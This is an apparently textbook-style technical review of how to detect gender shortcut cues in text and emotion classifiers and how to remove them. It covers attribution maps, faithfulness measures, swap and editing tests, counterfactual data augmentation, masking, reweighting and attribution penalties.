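In a planted test, the auditor knows which word to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the person reading the maps doesn't know the cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of each training set. They counted a model as reliant on the cue if adding it to images the model had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into the planted class, and as clean if it moved less than 10%.

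The researchers compared maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical, values above 0.75 are high, and values from 0.2 to 0.4 are weak. When the image contained the tag, Integrated Gradients maps from models that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.79 to the correct map, which highlights only the tag. The methods could therefore often confirm a visible cue that the researchers already suspected, but none did so reliably for the blurred background.

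False alarms were common, so a highlighted tag was little evidence that the model used it. On the dog photographs, gradient maps from the clean model resembled the correct map for a model that relied on the tag more closely (0.76) than that model's own maps did (0.71). With Integrated Gradients, the clean model's maps scored 0.77 and the reliant model's scored 0.79.

To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps of images without the tag. They conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem, but their numbers are less clear. The similarity for Integrated Gradients was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. However, an auditor normally has only one model and couldn't make this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, is more hopeful that some explanations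 can reveal unknown cues, but it also relies on comparing explanations from reliant and clean models.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier. For reliant models, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with maps from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Warning people about possible cues didn't lower the rating they gave after seeing these maps. The only group that rejected the reliant models, with a median rating of 2, had received the warning and saw importance scores for named concepts instead of maps.

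Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to text. One part must, because a map can't score a word that isn't there. If an auditor looks only at texts without "she", the maps won't show that the model relies on it. This is easier to avoid with text than with images, because an auditor can average the scores of every word in the vocabulary, as described in the previous section, whereas nobody has a complete list of the objects that might appear in an X-ray. The text counterpart of a blurred background is a property such as length or writing style. A word-level map is a poor way to find such a property because no single word carries it. It is unknown whether text maps produce as many false alarms as image maps, but the test with "fep" would help answer this for a particular classifier.

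### A benchmark built from gender words

The pretrained model has never seen the invented pronoun "dax", but it has seen "she" millions of times, often near words such as "kitchen". Wilming and colleagues studied how such associations affect attribution maps. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic novels and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. The model had to identify the version. Only the gender words differ between versions, so no other word predicts the label, and a correct map highlights only the gender words.

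In one dataset, they changed every gender word. In the other, they changed only the words that refer to the subject of the sentence, as in "He touches the heart of his Aunt". There, "he" and "his" are correct but "Aunt" is not. They scored each map by mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution that falls on the correct words:

mass accuracy = Σⱼ sⱼ hⱼ.

Here sⱼ is the score of word j, rescaled so that the scores are positive and add up to 1, and hⱼ is 1 for a correct word and 0 for any other. If a map of the example gives "he" 0.30, "his" 0.10, "Aunt" 0.25 and the remaining words 0.35, its mass accuracy is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. A map that put everything on "he" would have a mass accuracy of 1, because leaving out a correct word, which the model may not have needed, doesn't lower the result.

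Most methods scored below 0.25 on the subject-only dataset and often above 0.25 on the other dataset. So at least three quarters of a typical subject-only map fell on words that had no predictive value, even though the fine-tuned models classified 90% to 99% of the test sentences correctly. The scores are low partly because few words in each sentence are correct. In a ten-word sentence with two correct words, a map that scored every word equally would get 0.20. Integrated Gradients, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP did best on BERT.

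Mass accuracy rose when Wilming and colleagues retrained or fine-tuned BERT's embeddings on the balanced sentences, and it was generally higher still for a small model trained only on those sentences. They conclude that gender associations from pretraining shift attribution to the wrong words. That is plausible, but the small model also has only one layer of attention, and simpler models may be easier to explain. BERT also did worse on the dataset with all gender words changed when they fine-tuned its attention layers as well as its embeddings. If pretraining were the whole explanation, the extra fine-tuning should have helped.

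Their definition of a correct map also differs from faithfulness, because it depends on whether a word predicts the label in the data, not on whether the model used it. If BERT treats "kitchen" as a sign that a sentence is about a woman, a map that highlights "kitchen" is faithful but gets a low score. Such a map would give an auditor a useful warning about the model. To tell it apart from a mistaken map, the auditor has to change "kitchen" and check whether the output changes.

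### Measuring faithfulness without a correct map

Auditors can also estimate faithfulness by removing words with high scores. If the model used those words, its confidence should fall. Comprehensiveness measures this fall:

comprehensiveness = average over q of [p(text) − p(text without its top q% of words)].

Here p is the probability of the label that the model originally predicted. Sufficiency keeps only the top words and measures how much confidence is lost:

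sufficiency = average over q of [p(text) − p(top q% of words only)].

A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) averages both measures over q = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and shows that faithfulness measures can contradict each other. For one film review, LIME's map ranked last of four on sufficiency but first on a measure of how many words must be removed before the label changes.

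To find out which measures to trust, Chan and colleagues paired maps from real attribution methods with maps of random numbers and counted how often each measure ranked the real map higher. On BERT, comprehensiveness did so 77% of the time and sufficiency 74%. A cruder measure, whether deleting the single top word changes the label, did so only 8% of the time, probably because one deletion rarely changes a label and most pairs therefore tie. The real maps included averaged gradients, which did badly in the planted test, so even an ideal measure might not reach 100%. Still, comprehensiveness and sufficiency ranked random numbers above a real map about a quarter of the time, which makes them more suitable for comparing methods over many texts than for checking one map.

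### Whether maps are equally good for women and men

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) used these two measures and five others to test whether map quality depends on the gender in the text. Two of the five are softer versions of the first two, and partly mask words instead of deleting them. The other three measure how concentrated a map is and how much it changes when the input changes slightly. The study covered six attribution methods and five language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

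The texts came from four datasets. Two were the male and female sentences that Wilming and colleagues had written. For the third, Dhaini and colleagues had a language model write 1,675 pairs of sentences, such as "As a woman CFO, she cut budgets ruthlessly" and the same sentence about a man. The task was to classify each sentence as matching a stereotype or not. The fourth was COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, which Dhaini and colleagues converted into short texts.

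They compared the genders in 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run. The scores differed significantly at the 5% level in 3,647 of these (72.4%), compared with about 5% expected by chance alone. In 2,761 (54.8%), the averages differed by at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small but not negligible. Differences of at least this size appeared in 49% of the comparisons for Integrated Gradients, 57% for LIME and 59% for SHAP.

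Differences were most frequent when gender was the label. The two softer faithfulness measures differed by gender in more than 95% of runs on the sentences from Wilming and colleagues, but in fewer than 40% on COMPAS and fewer than 20% on the stereotype pairs. The figures for ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency stayed higher, at 63% and 71.5%. An emotion classifier would be more like COMPAS and the stereotype pairs, since it does not predict gender.

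Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on the balanced sentences, so that no earlier text could have biased them. More than 80% of the runs still showed a difference, and they conclude that the attribution methods themselves contribute to it. The difference could also come from the rule a model learns. Equal accuracy for the two genders wouldn't rule this out, because a model can separate them perfectly with the rule "female if the sentence contains a female word, otherwise male". Deleting "she" would then change the prediction, while deleting "he" would not. Comprehensiveness would be high for women and zero for men even if every map was exactly right.

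An attribution method that works on texts about women may not work equally well on texts about men. If "she" has an average score of +0.41 and "he" only −0.10, the model may rely more on "she", or the method may be missing the effect of "he". Comparing the model's output for each pronoun with its output for a neutral version of the sentence would help show which is true.

### Confirming a cue by editing real text

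An auditor who suspects a word can also test it directly by editing it out of real texts. Ravuru and Srivastava do this in *UNMASK* after their statistical tests produce a list of candidate cues. They first screen each candidate on texts where the cue and the label disagree. For "she" and sadness, these are the angry texts with "she". A model that relies on the pronoun will mislabel these texts as sad more often than angry texts without "she".

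Suppose the classifier labels 18 of 100 angry texts with "she" as sad, and 32 of 400 angry texts without it. The error rates are 18% and 8%, and the test statistic is

z = (0.18 − 0.08) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/100 + 1/400)) = 2.98,

where 0.10 is the error rate for all 500 texts. This exceeds the value of 2.33 needed for a one-sided test at the 1% level, so "she" goes on to the next stage. Ravuru and Srivastava run this screen on the training data. Texts held back from training would be safer, because a model may have memorised the correct labels of its training texts.

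The higher error rate could still come from a topic such as break-ups, so the next stage removes the cue itself. GPT-4o rewrites each text with as few changes as possible, keeping the correct label the same and without replacing the cue with a near-synonym. A program checks that the cue is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without seeing the correct label. If either check fails, GPT-4o rewrites the text again with feedback.

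For each accepted edit, Ravuru and Srivastava compute the paired change

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where the label is the one the cue predicts. They count a cue as used if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level. A person who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the cue.

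This test can handle cues that have no opposite. "Make-up" has no male version to swap in, but an editor can change "She fixed her make-up and left" to "She fixed her hair and left". The edit still needs care, because "hair" may also be a proxy cue. People often disagree about emotion labels, which makes them harder to preserve than the labels in these tasks, so human raters should check a larger sample of the edits. Similar edits to neutral words would help show how much the output changes when the cue stays in place.

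### What the edits confirmed

This test produced the inference counts given earlier, nine of ten candidates on BERT and six on RoBERTa. In the clearest case, removing words the two sentences shared lowered BERT's probability for "entailment" (one sentence follows from the other) by 15 points. Removing negation words lowered the probability for "contradiction" by 7.9 points.

The candidate that failed on both models had the highest odds ratio, 10.0. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The general point is right, but this example is weak evidence for it because the test had only 27 pairs of texts. Removing the cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation words, and by their own estimate the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. A rare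 kinship term in an emotion dataset could also fail because too few texts contain it, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignores the term.

The drops were much larger for toxicity in online comments. Removing words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 42.6 to 52.1 points. None of the ten candidates contained the dataset's gender terms, "male" and "female", so these figures don't directly measure the effect of gender words. They are also upper limits on the effect of the words tested, because the edit removed all the candidate cues in a comment together, and part of the drop may come from removing an insult in the same comment.

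Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, a drop of 66.8 points on BERT. Insults are surely evidence of toxicity, so a large drop doesn't mean that a word is a shortcut.

For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava tested five candidate words on short film reviews and eight on long ones, and none passed. The average drops were 0.3 and 0.7 points, and none was significant. They had expected this, because the candidates were words such as "terrible" and "superb", which are legitimate evidence of sentiment. The experiment used one BERT model per dataset, each trained once.

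No gender word was among the candidates, so this result doesn't show that emotion classifiers are safe from gender shortcuts. It also doesn't show that BERT ignores "terrible", because the edited review still had to be negative and its other words could support the same prediction. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the information about all eight candidates from the model's internal representations, accuracy on the long reviews fell from 92% to 72%. That method probably erased other information about sentiment too, but the drop would be unlikely if the model had learned to ignore these words.

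A cue can also fall below the three-point threshold when the model is already confident. Lowering the logit from 5 to 4 reduces the probability by about one point, while lowering it from 0 to −1 reduces it by about 23 points. An audit of gender words should therefore include texts with no clear emotion word and report changes in logits as well as probabilities.

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed cues to repair their models. For toxicity, they measured worst-group accuracy, which here means accuracy on the combination of label and identity where the model does worst. People had marked the comments for eight identities, such as Muslim or female. Retraining only BERT's last layer on texts balanced by label and confirmed cue raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier model retrained using hand-labeled groups did about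 as well (70.1%).

It is less certain that confirming the cues first improved the repair. For BERT on toxicity, nine of the ten candidates also passed a stricter test that removed one cue at a time. Using those nine gave 71.8% and using all ten gave 70.7%, a smaller difference than the variation of about two points between training runs. On sentiment, the same repair with the unconfirmed cues hardly changed accuracy on the long reviews but lowered it from 79.0% to 75.3% on tweets. The sentiment result comes from one run, but it is a reason not to repair a model for a cue it may not be using as a shortcut.

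### When the swap test and the map disagree

If the swap test and the map conflict about whether a gender word matters, the swap test should carry more weight. It measures a change in the model's output, while the map only estimates each word's contribution.

Before comparing swap gaps with attribution scores, the auditor should decide what counts as a positive result for each. A swap gap counts if it is clearly larger than the gap from swaps that keep the gender the same, such as one woman's name for another. An attribution score counts if the gender cue's average absolute score is well above that of neutral words with a similar frequency. The map should also come from a method that has passed a planted test on the same kind of model.

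| Swap test | Map | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | High scores for gender cues | Treat the model as relying on gender words, and edit real texts to estimate the effect in ordinary use |
| Gap | Low scores for gender cues | Accept the swap result and look for the fault in the map |
| No gap | High scores for gender cues | Don't report a gender shortcut yet; test ambiguous and edited real texts |
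| No gap | Low scores for gender cues | Report no reliance on the words and kinds of text tested, and go on to proxy cues |

If there is a gap but the gender cues have low scores, the auditor should first check whether the software discarded "she" and "he" as stopwords. With leave-one-out, removing one pronoun may have little effect because another remains in the sentence. The effect may also appear in another word's score, as with "slammed" in the earlier example, so the auditor should compare the maps of both versions word by word.

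If the gender cues have high scores but there is no average gap, the model may be responding to any mention of a person, regardless of gender. Positive and negative gaps may also have cancelled out, which the mean absolute gap will show. The test sentences may also have contained such clear emotion words that the pronoun made no difference. If the output still doesn't change in ambiguous texts or in edited real ones, and the test has enough pairs to detect an effect that would matter, the auditor should treat the high score as a false alarm and leave the word alone.

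## Removing gender cues from the training data

Once the auditor has confirmed that an emotion classifier relies on gender words, the developer can change the training data so that those words no longer predict an emotion, then retrain the classifier. The table compares four ways to change the data.

| Procedure | What happens to "She shouted at her husband" | Main cost | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
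| Masking | "___ shouted at ___ ___" | Loses information about relationships | Leaving gender words off the list |
| Neutral words | "They shouted at their spouse" | Sentences need new grammar | "They was upset" |
| Swapped copies | The original stays, and "He shouted at his wife" joins it with the same label | Twice as much training text | Wrong form of "her", or names that don't match the pronouns |
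| Rebalancing | The text stays the same but counts for more or less in training | Deleted texts, or a few texts with very large weights | Treating a difference between topics as a difference between genders |

### Masking and neutral words

To mask gender words, the developer lists them and either deletes each one from the text or replaces it with the same placeholder. *Bias in Bios* (2019), which studied classifiers that predict people's occupations from their biographies, used a list of eight pronouns, three titles and the subject's first name. In emotion data, that list would leave "my husband" and "actress" in place.

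Deleting names can make it unclear who did what. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, describes numbered placeholders that keep people distinct, such as "E1" for Mary and "E2" for Jan. But Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, point out that the texts a classifier processes in use still contain names, so any association between names and gender can return.

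The same problem affects every word that the developer masks only in the training data. If the fine-tuning texts never contain "she", they can't correct what the pretrained model already associates with it. *Gender Bias in BERT* tested this with classifiers that rate the sentiment of film reviews, using 63 combinations of pretrained model, training data and word list. The classifiers trained on the original reviews, on reviews without gender words, or on a male and a female version of each review. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the classifier still scored one gender significantly higher. The paper names five of the six exceptions, and all five had trained on the paired versions. Because even a small difference can be significant with 25,000 test reviews, the count is weak evidence of how large the bias is. Still, the researchers conclude that the bias came mostly from the pretrained models.

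Editing the pretraining text can help reduce gender shortcuts, although few developers of emotion classifiers can do it. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped pronouns in pretraining documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. This narrowed the accuracy gap between sentences that matched the stereotype and those that contradicted it, in both model sizes tested.

An easier solution is to mask the same words in every text the classifier receives after training. "She was upset" and "He was upset" then become the same input, so the swap gap for words on the list is exactly zero, whatever the pretrained model has learned.

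Masking also removes legitimate evidence. "My husband died" becomes "My ___ died", which could be about a spouse or a pet. Neutral replacements, such as "spouse" for "husband", keep the relationship but often require other changes to the sentence. "She was" becomes "they were", "she's" becomes "they are" or "they have", and "her" becomes "them" or "their". Herbert and colleagues avoided most of these problems by replacing "he" and "she" with "this person", and "man" and "woman" with "adult".

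*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* instead replaced male words with their female equivalents, so that every letter appeared to describe a woman. The researchers avoided "they" because it could have disrupted the grammar. Replacing female words with male ones would have meant deciding whether each "her" should become "him" or "his", whereas "him" always becomes "her" and "his" usually does. The resulting words are still gendered, but they no longer distinguish male applicants from female ones.

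### Adding swapped copies

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation, in which the developer copies each training text, swaps the gender words in the copy, and keeps the original label.

In the invented dataset used earlier, "she" appeared in 200 sadness texts and 100 anger texts, while "he" appeared in 100 and 200. No text contained both. In the copies, every "he" becomes "she", so the sadness texts with "she" increase to 200 + 100 and the anger texts with "she" to 100 + 200:

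| | Sadness | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "she" | 300 | 300 |
| Does not contain "she" | 700 | 700 |

The odds ratio falls from 2.67 to

(300 × 700) / (300 × 700) = 1.

The result is exactly 1 because the original counts for "he" mirrored those for "she". If "he" had appeared in 100 texts with each label, the new counts for "she" would be 300 and 200, with an odds ratio of 1.71, and "he" would have the same counts and odds ratio. Adding swapped copies makes male and female words equally predictive, but both can still predict sadness, which may be reasonable if people often write about others when they are sad.

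As in a swap test, the developer should leave out texts in which the swap makes no sense or changes the evidence for the label. The swapped copies also repeat any mistakes in the labels. If raters marked an angry woman as sad, the classifier learns from the copy that a man who behaves the same way is sad too, so it treats the two genders equally but gets the emotion wrong for both.

Doubling the data roughly doubles the training time. To avoid this, *It's All in the Name* (2019) replaces about half of the texts with gender-swapped versions instead of adding copies. In the invented dataset, swapping a random half would leave "she" in about 150 texts of each label.

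### Mistakes in swapped text

As in a swap test, "her" may become "him" or "his", so the software needs to identify each word's part of speech. Words with several meanings cause other errors. Tokpo and Calders found that a widely used word list turned a woman's degrees into "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The same list lacked "herself", so another text described a man "teaching herself some Python". Informal kinship terms such as "hubby" and "sis" are also easy to miss, and emotion datasets drawn from social media probably contain many of them.

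Swapping gendered words but leaving names unchanged produces texts in which "she" refers to Mark. An early method avoided this by not swapping words that refer to a named person, but those texts keep their original imbalance. *It's All in the Name* instead pairs male and female names that are similar in frequency and in how strongly they signal gender.

Tokpo and Calders tested how swapping names affected a toxicity classifier, using comments they had sampled so that gender and label went together. With the original training data, the share of toxic comments the classifier detected differed by 94 percentage points between the genders. Swapping gender words reduced the difference to 4.7 points, and swapping names as well reduced it to 2.1. The false-alarm rate on harmless comments still differed by about 13 points after either swap, down from 94.

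They also trained a language model to write the swapped texts. It corrected many of the grammatical errors and slightly reduced the gender gap in a job-prediction task, but the word list with names did better on toxicity. The model also sometimes changed more than gender. In one comment, it changed "I couldn't read" to "I didn't even read". In emotion data, a change like that could turn frustration into indifference while the label stayed the same.

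### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing one noun can require changes throughout the sentence. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta" when the engineer is a woman. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automated this in four steps:

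1. Analyse the sentence to find how its words depend on one another.
2. Change the gender of a noun that refers to a person.
3. Use a statistical model of agreement to infer which other words must change.
4. Generate the new form of each of those words.

The method produced the correct form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. These figures make it look more accurate than it is, because most words don't need to change. It found about 74% of the gender markings that did need to change in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. It often missed the second noun in phrases such as "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer). Even so, training language models on the edited text reduced a measure of gender stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 across four languages.

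In emotion data, one word can carry both the emotion and the writer's gender, a problem that Zmigrod and colleagues did not face. In Spanish, a furious woman writes "estoy furiosa" and a furious man writes "estoy furioso". Masking the adjective would delete the best evidence of the emotion. A gender swap would have to start from the adjective, because the sentence contains no noun.

### Rebalancing labels within each gender

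Rebalancing evens out how often each pronoun appears under each label without rewording any text. The simplest way is to delete texts. In the invented dataset, the developer would remove 100 of the 200 sadness texts with "she" and 100 of the 200 anger texts with "he". Both pronouns would then appear equally often under each label, but the dataset would be a fifth smaller.

Weighting keeps every text but changes how much it counts in the training loss:

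weight = P(cue) × P(label) / P(cue and label).

Sadness texts with "she" get a weight of 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.75, and anger texts with "she" get 1.5, so each group counts as 150 texts. Texts without "she" get a weight of 1.17 for sadness and 0.875 for anger. The overall odds ratio is then 1.

The weights can create a new association between "she" and emotion if topics explain the old one. They divide every odds ratio for "she" by 2.67, including those that were already 1. In the earlier example, where break-ups accounted for the whole link between "she" and sadness, the odds ratio within each topic would fall from 1 to 0.375. A classifier that can recognise break-ups from other words could then learn that "she" signals anger. Swapped copies don't cause this, because each copy keeps the topic of its original. A developer who prefers weights should calculate them separately for each topic.

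Rare combinations of words and emotions are another problem for reweighting. If a kinship term appears in 12 sadness texts and no anger texts, no weights can balance the term across the two emotions. If it appears in one anger text, that text gets a large weight, so any error in its label matters more. With the 27 emotions in GoEmotions, there would be many such combinations.

Rebalancing the training data doesn't swap words, so it avoids creating ungrammatical text in any language. If the dataset records the writer's gender, rebalancing can also balance labels by that gender, even for posts with no gender words.

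### Swapped copies on an emotion task

Herbert and colleagues used gender-swapped copies to test emotion predictions by large language models. They took 1,000 captions that software had generated from photographs of people and wrote female, male and neutral versions of each. They then had GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek, LLaMA 3.3, TinyLLaMA and Mistral-7B choose, from a list of 26 emotions, the ones the person was likely to feel.

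For each emotion, the researchers used a chi-square test to compare its share of the labels predicted for women with its share of those predicted for men. They conclude that most of the models were biased on at least one emotion, but only three of the six had a significant result:

| Model | Emotions with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Doubt/confusion |
| Mistral-7B | Pleasure |
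| LLaMA 3.3 | Anticipation, sensitivity |
| GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek, TinyLLaMA | None |

Four of the 155 tests were significant. (DeepSeek never predicted sensitivity, so one test was impossible.) At the 5% level, this many tests on two unrelated sets of captions would produce about eight significant results by chance. The largest chi-square value was 8.4, and a Bonferroni correction for 155 tests would require about 12.9. These results therefore don't establish that any of the six models was biased.

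They don't show that the models were unbiased either, because the test ignores the pairing of captions. Both versions of a caption describe the same scene and usually get similar labels, so the totals for women and men differ less by chance than they would with unrelated captions. The eight expected false alarms are therefore an upper limit, and the test can miss real differences. Suppose a model predicts sadness for 100 female captions and 80 male ones, out of 3,000 labels for each gender. The chi-square value is about 2.1, below the 3.84 needed for significance. Now suppose that 75 captions got the label in both versions, 25 only in the female version and 5 only in the male version. McNemar's test, which uses only the captions where the two versions differ, gives

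(25 − 5)² / (25 + 5) = 13.3,

which is strong evidence of a difference.

A better analysis would use McNemar's test for each emotion and correct for the number of tests. It would also report how often the swap changed any label, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. Rewording captions without changing the gender, for example from "woman" to "lady", would show how much the labels vary with wording alone. The analysis would also compare the total number of labels, because a model that gave women more of every emotion in equal proportion would pass a test based on shares. Mistral predicted 3,008 labels for women and 2,920 for men.

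### Prompting and fine-tuning Mistral

Herbert and colleagues then tried to reduce gender differences in Mistral's predictions. In one prompt, they told the model to disregard any gender bias. In another, they included a pair of identically labeled example captions, one about a woman and one about a man. In a third, they asked the model to explain its reasoning before answering.

For fine-tuning, the researchers took 100 other captions in both gender versions with the same labels. They repeated each of the 200 texts ten times, shuffling the order of the labels so that the model wouldn't learn it. The average chi-square values in this table come from the paper's 26 results for each method:

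| Method | Significant emotions out of 26 | Average chi-square | Labels per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| Instruction to disregard bias | 1 | 0.74 | 3.2 |
| Paired examples in the prompt | 5 | 1.73 | 5.2 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 1 | 0.87 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on swapped captions | 0 | 0.31 | 5.7 |

Going from one significant emotion to none is weak evidence that fine-tuning worked, because one of 26 tests could easily be significant by chance. The fall in the average from 0.90 to 0.31 is better evidence, since it reflects all 26 emotions. The instruction and the request for reasoning made little difference. The paired examples seem to have made matters worse. Five significant results would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the tests were independent, but some emotions tend to occur together, so the true probability is higher.

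The study doesn't report accuracy, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned model still recognised emotions. In the workshop version of the paper, Herbert and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on 100 captions in female, male and neutral versions, and again found no significant differences. But that model gave each caption about 21 of the 26 labels and never predicted anger. Because it assigned nearly every emotion to everyone, its predictions could differ little between women and men. The fine-tuned model in the revised version gave fewer labels and did predict anger, but its labels still need to be compared with the annotators' labels.

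### Training on captions about one gender

The revised version also describes two models fine-tuned on unbalanced data, one on 200 captions about women and the other on 200 about men. Both then labeled the same 1,000 neutral captions. Their predictions differed significantly for 14 of the 26 emotions, including these:

| Emotion | Trained on women | Trained on men |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 79 | 20 |
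| Fatigue | 71 | 24 |
| Surprise | 102 | 36 |
| Fear | 23 | 59 |
| Disquietment | 76 | 188 |

Anger was almost equal, at 20 and 17, and the difference in sadness (48 and 33) was not significant, so the results don't match the stereotype of angry men and sad women.

The two training sets also came from different photographs. If the women's set happened to include more hospital scenes, the model would learn to predict suffering more often, regardless of the gender of the people shown. Herbert and colleagues mention uneven sampling as a possible explanation.

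Two further runs would help separate the causes. Fine-tuning on two random sets of captions about women would show how much predictions vary when gender stays the same. Fine-tuning on female and male versions of the same captions would isolate the effect of the gender words.

### Proxy cues left after masking

The April 2026 study of 8,992 recommendation letters for applicants to a medical residency program measured how much information about gender remains after gender words are removed. When the letters still contained pronouns and titles, a DistilBERT model identified the applicant's gender with 99.9% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the male words with female ones and trained three models on the edited letters.

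Accuracy is misleading here because 69% of the letters were about men, so a model that always answered "male" would be right 69% of the time. Average recall, the mean of the share of women and the share of men that the model identifies correctly, is more informative because such a model would score only 50%. The last row of the table gives the results after the researchers also masked the words that SHAP had ranked as most predictive.

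| Letters | DistilBERT: accuracy | DistilBERT: average recall | RoBERTa: accuracy | RoBERTa: average recall | Llama 2: accuracy | Llama 2: average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender words made female | 63.3% | 57.3% | 61.0% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 56.3% |
| SHAP words masked as well | 59.7% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.0% | 69.0% | 50.0% |

The researchers describe 63% accuracy as well above chance, although always answering "male" would have scored higher. The average recall of 57.3% still shows that some gender information remained, since it is roughly four standard errors above 50% with about 900 test letters. But the signal was weak, and DistilBERT identified only 40% of the women.

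SHAP linked words such as "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children" to women, and "respectful", "military", "combat" and "humble" to men. The researchers masked the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender and retrained the models. DistilBERT's average recall fell by only 1.3 points, and RoBERTa's rose by two. Llama 2's average recall dropped to 50% because it predicted "male" for almost every letter. That looks more like failed training than successful removal of gender cues, especially since its accuracy rose.

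How much gender information remains in the data depends on the kind of text. *TaCo* (2023) trained RoBERTa to predict gender from about 400,000 biographies, and accuracy fell only from 99% to 90% after the researchers removed explicit gender words. In patient notes, *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (2021) found that deleting 20 words reduced a BERT model's performance at predicting gender to chance. The model made only one training pass through the data, though, and the researchers warn that a model could still learn other signs of gender.

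These studies tested whether a model could predict gender, but not whether a classifier used gender for another task. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) offers some evidence on the second question, also from the biographies. An occupation classifier trained without gender words still identified men's and women's occupations at different rates, with a typical gap of about 11 percentage points. No comparable figure seems to exist for emotion classifiers.

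### Why masking can move a shortcut

Masking can make a proxy cue more important to the classifier. Suppose that in the invented dataset, "make-up" appears only in texts with "she", in a fifth of those labelled sadness (40 texts) and a fifth of those labelled anger (20 texts). Before masking, "make-up" adds no information about the label beyond what "she" provides, and a linear model can leave its weight at zero. After masking, two thirds of the texts with "make-up" are labelled sadness, but the classifier can no longer use the pronoun, so "make-up" can take on the weight of 0.69 that "she" had in the toy classifier. The shortcut now affects fewer texts, but a swap test on pronouns would not detect it.

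Adding swapped copies has the same weakness, because it doubles the counts for "make-up" to 80 sadness texts and 40 anger texts, so the word remains just as predictive of sadness. Weighting by gender works better here, because the 40 sadness texts count as 30 and the 20 anger texts also count as 30. But this works only when the proxy predicts the emotion through gender alone. If "make-up" is also more common in sad texts about women than in angry ones, some of the association will remain.

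Some proxy cues, such as "delightful", are also evidence of joy and should stay, so masking every proxy cue isn't a good answer either. To be more selective, the developer can train a separate model to predict gender from the masked emotion texts, list the words it relies on most, and check which of them also predict an emotion label without being about feeling. The next step for a word like "make-up" is the editing test from the previous section.

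## Changing the training objective or the model

A developer can also leave the texts unchanged, keeping "husband" in "My husband died", and instead change how the classifier learns or edit it after training. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from classifiers of hate speech, toxic comments and sentiment. The main exception is Odbal and colleagues' work on emotion detection.

### Penalising attributions

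An attribution penalty adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ (attribution score of each listed word)².

The developer lists the gender cues, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then lowers the scores on the listed words but slightly reduces accuracy on the training labels.

The toy classifier shows how much strength matters. Two thirds of its 300 texts with "she" are sad, and the attribution of "she" is simply its weight. If those texts contain no other evidence and "upset" keeps its weight of 0.20, the penalty has these effects:

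| λ | Weight of "she" | P(sadness) for "She was upset" | P(sadness) for "He was upset" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

With λ at 0.1, the weight has almost halved, but swapping the pronoun still changes the predicted label.

The idea goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, who penalised gradients. Their extra term is

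λ × Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²,

where A_d is 1 for every input the developer marks as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and p_k is the probability of label k. They tested it on pictures of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the square gave away the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network got 55% of the test pictures right, against 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Penalising the corners brought accuracy back to about that level. They planted no such cue in text.

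The penalty may not need many marked examples. In a simpler image task with two equally good rules, marking about 5% of the training images was enough to make the network switch rules. Fifty images, or 0.2%, were enough when every training batch included them.

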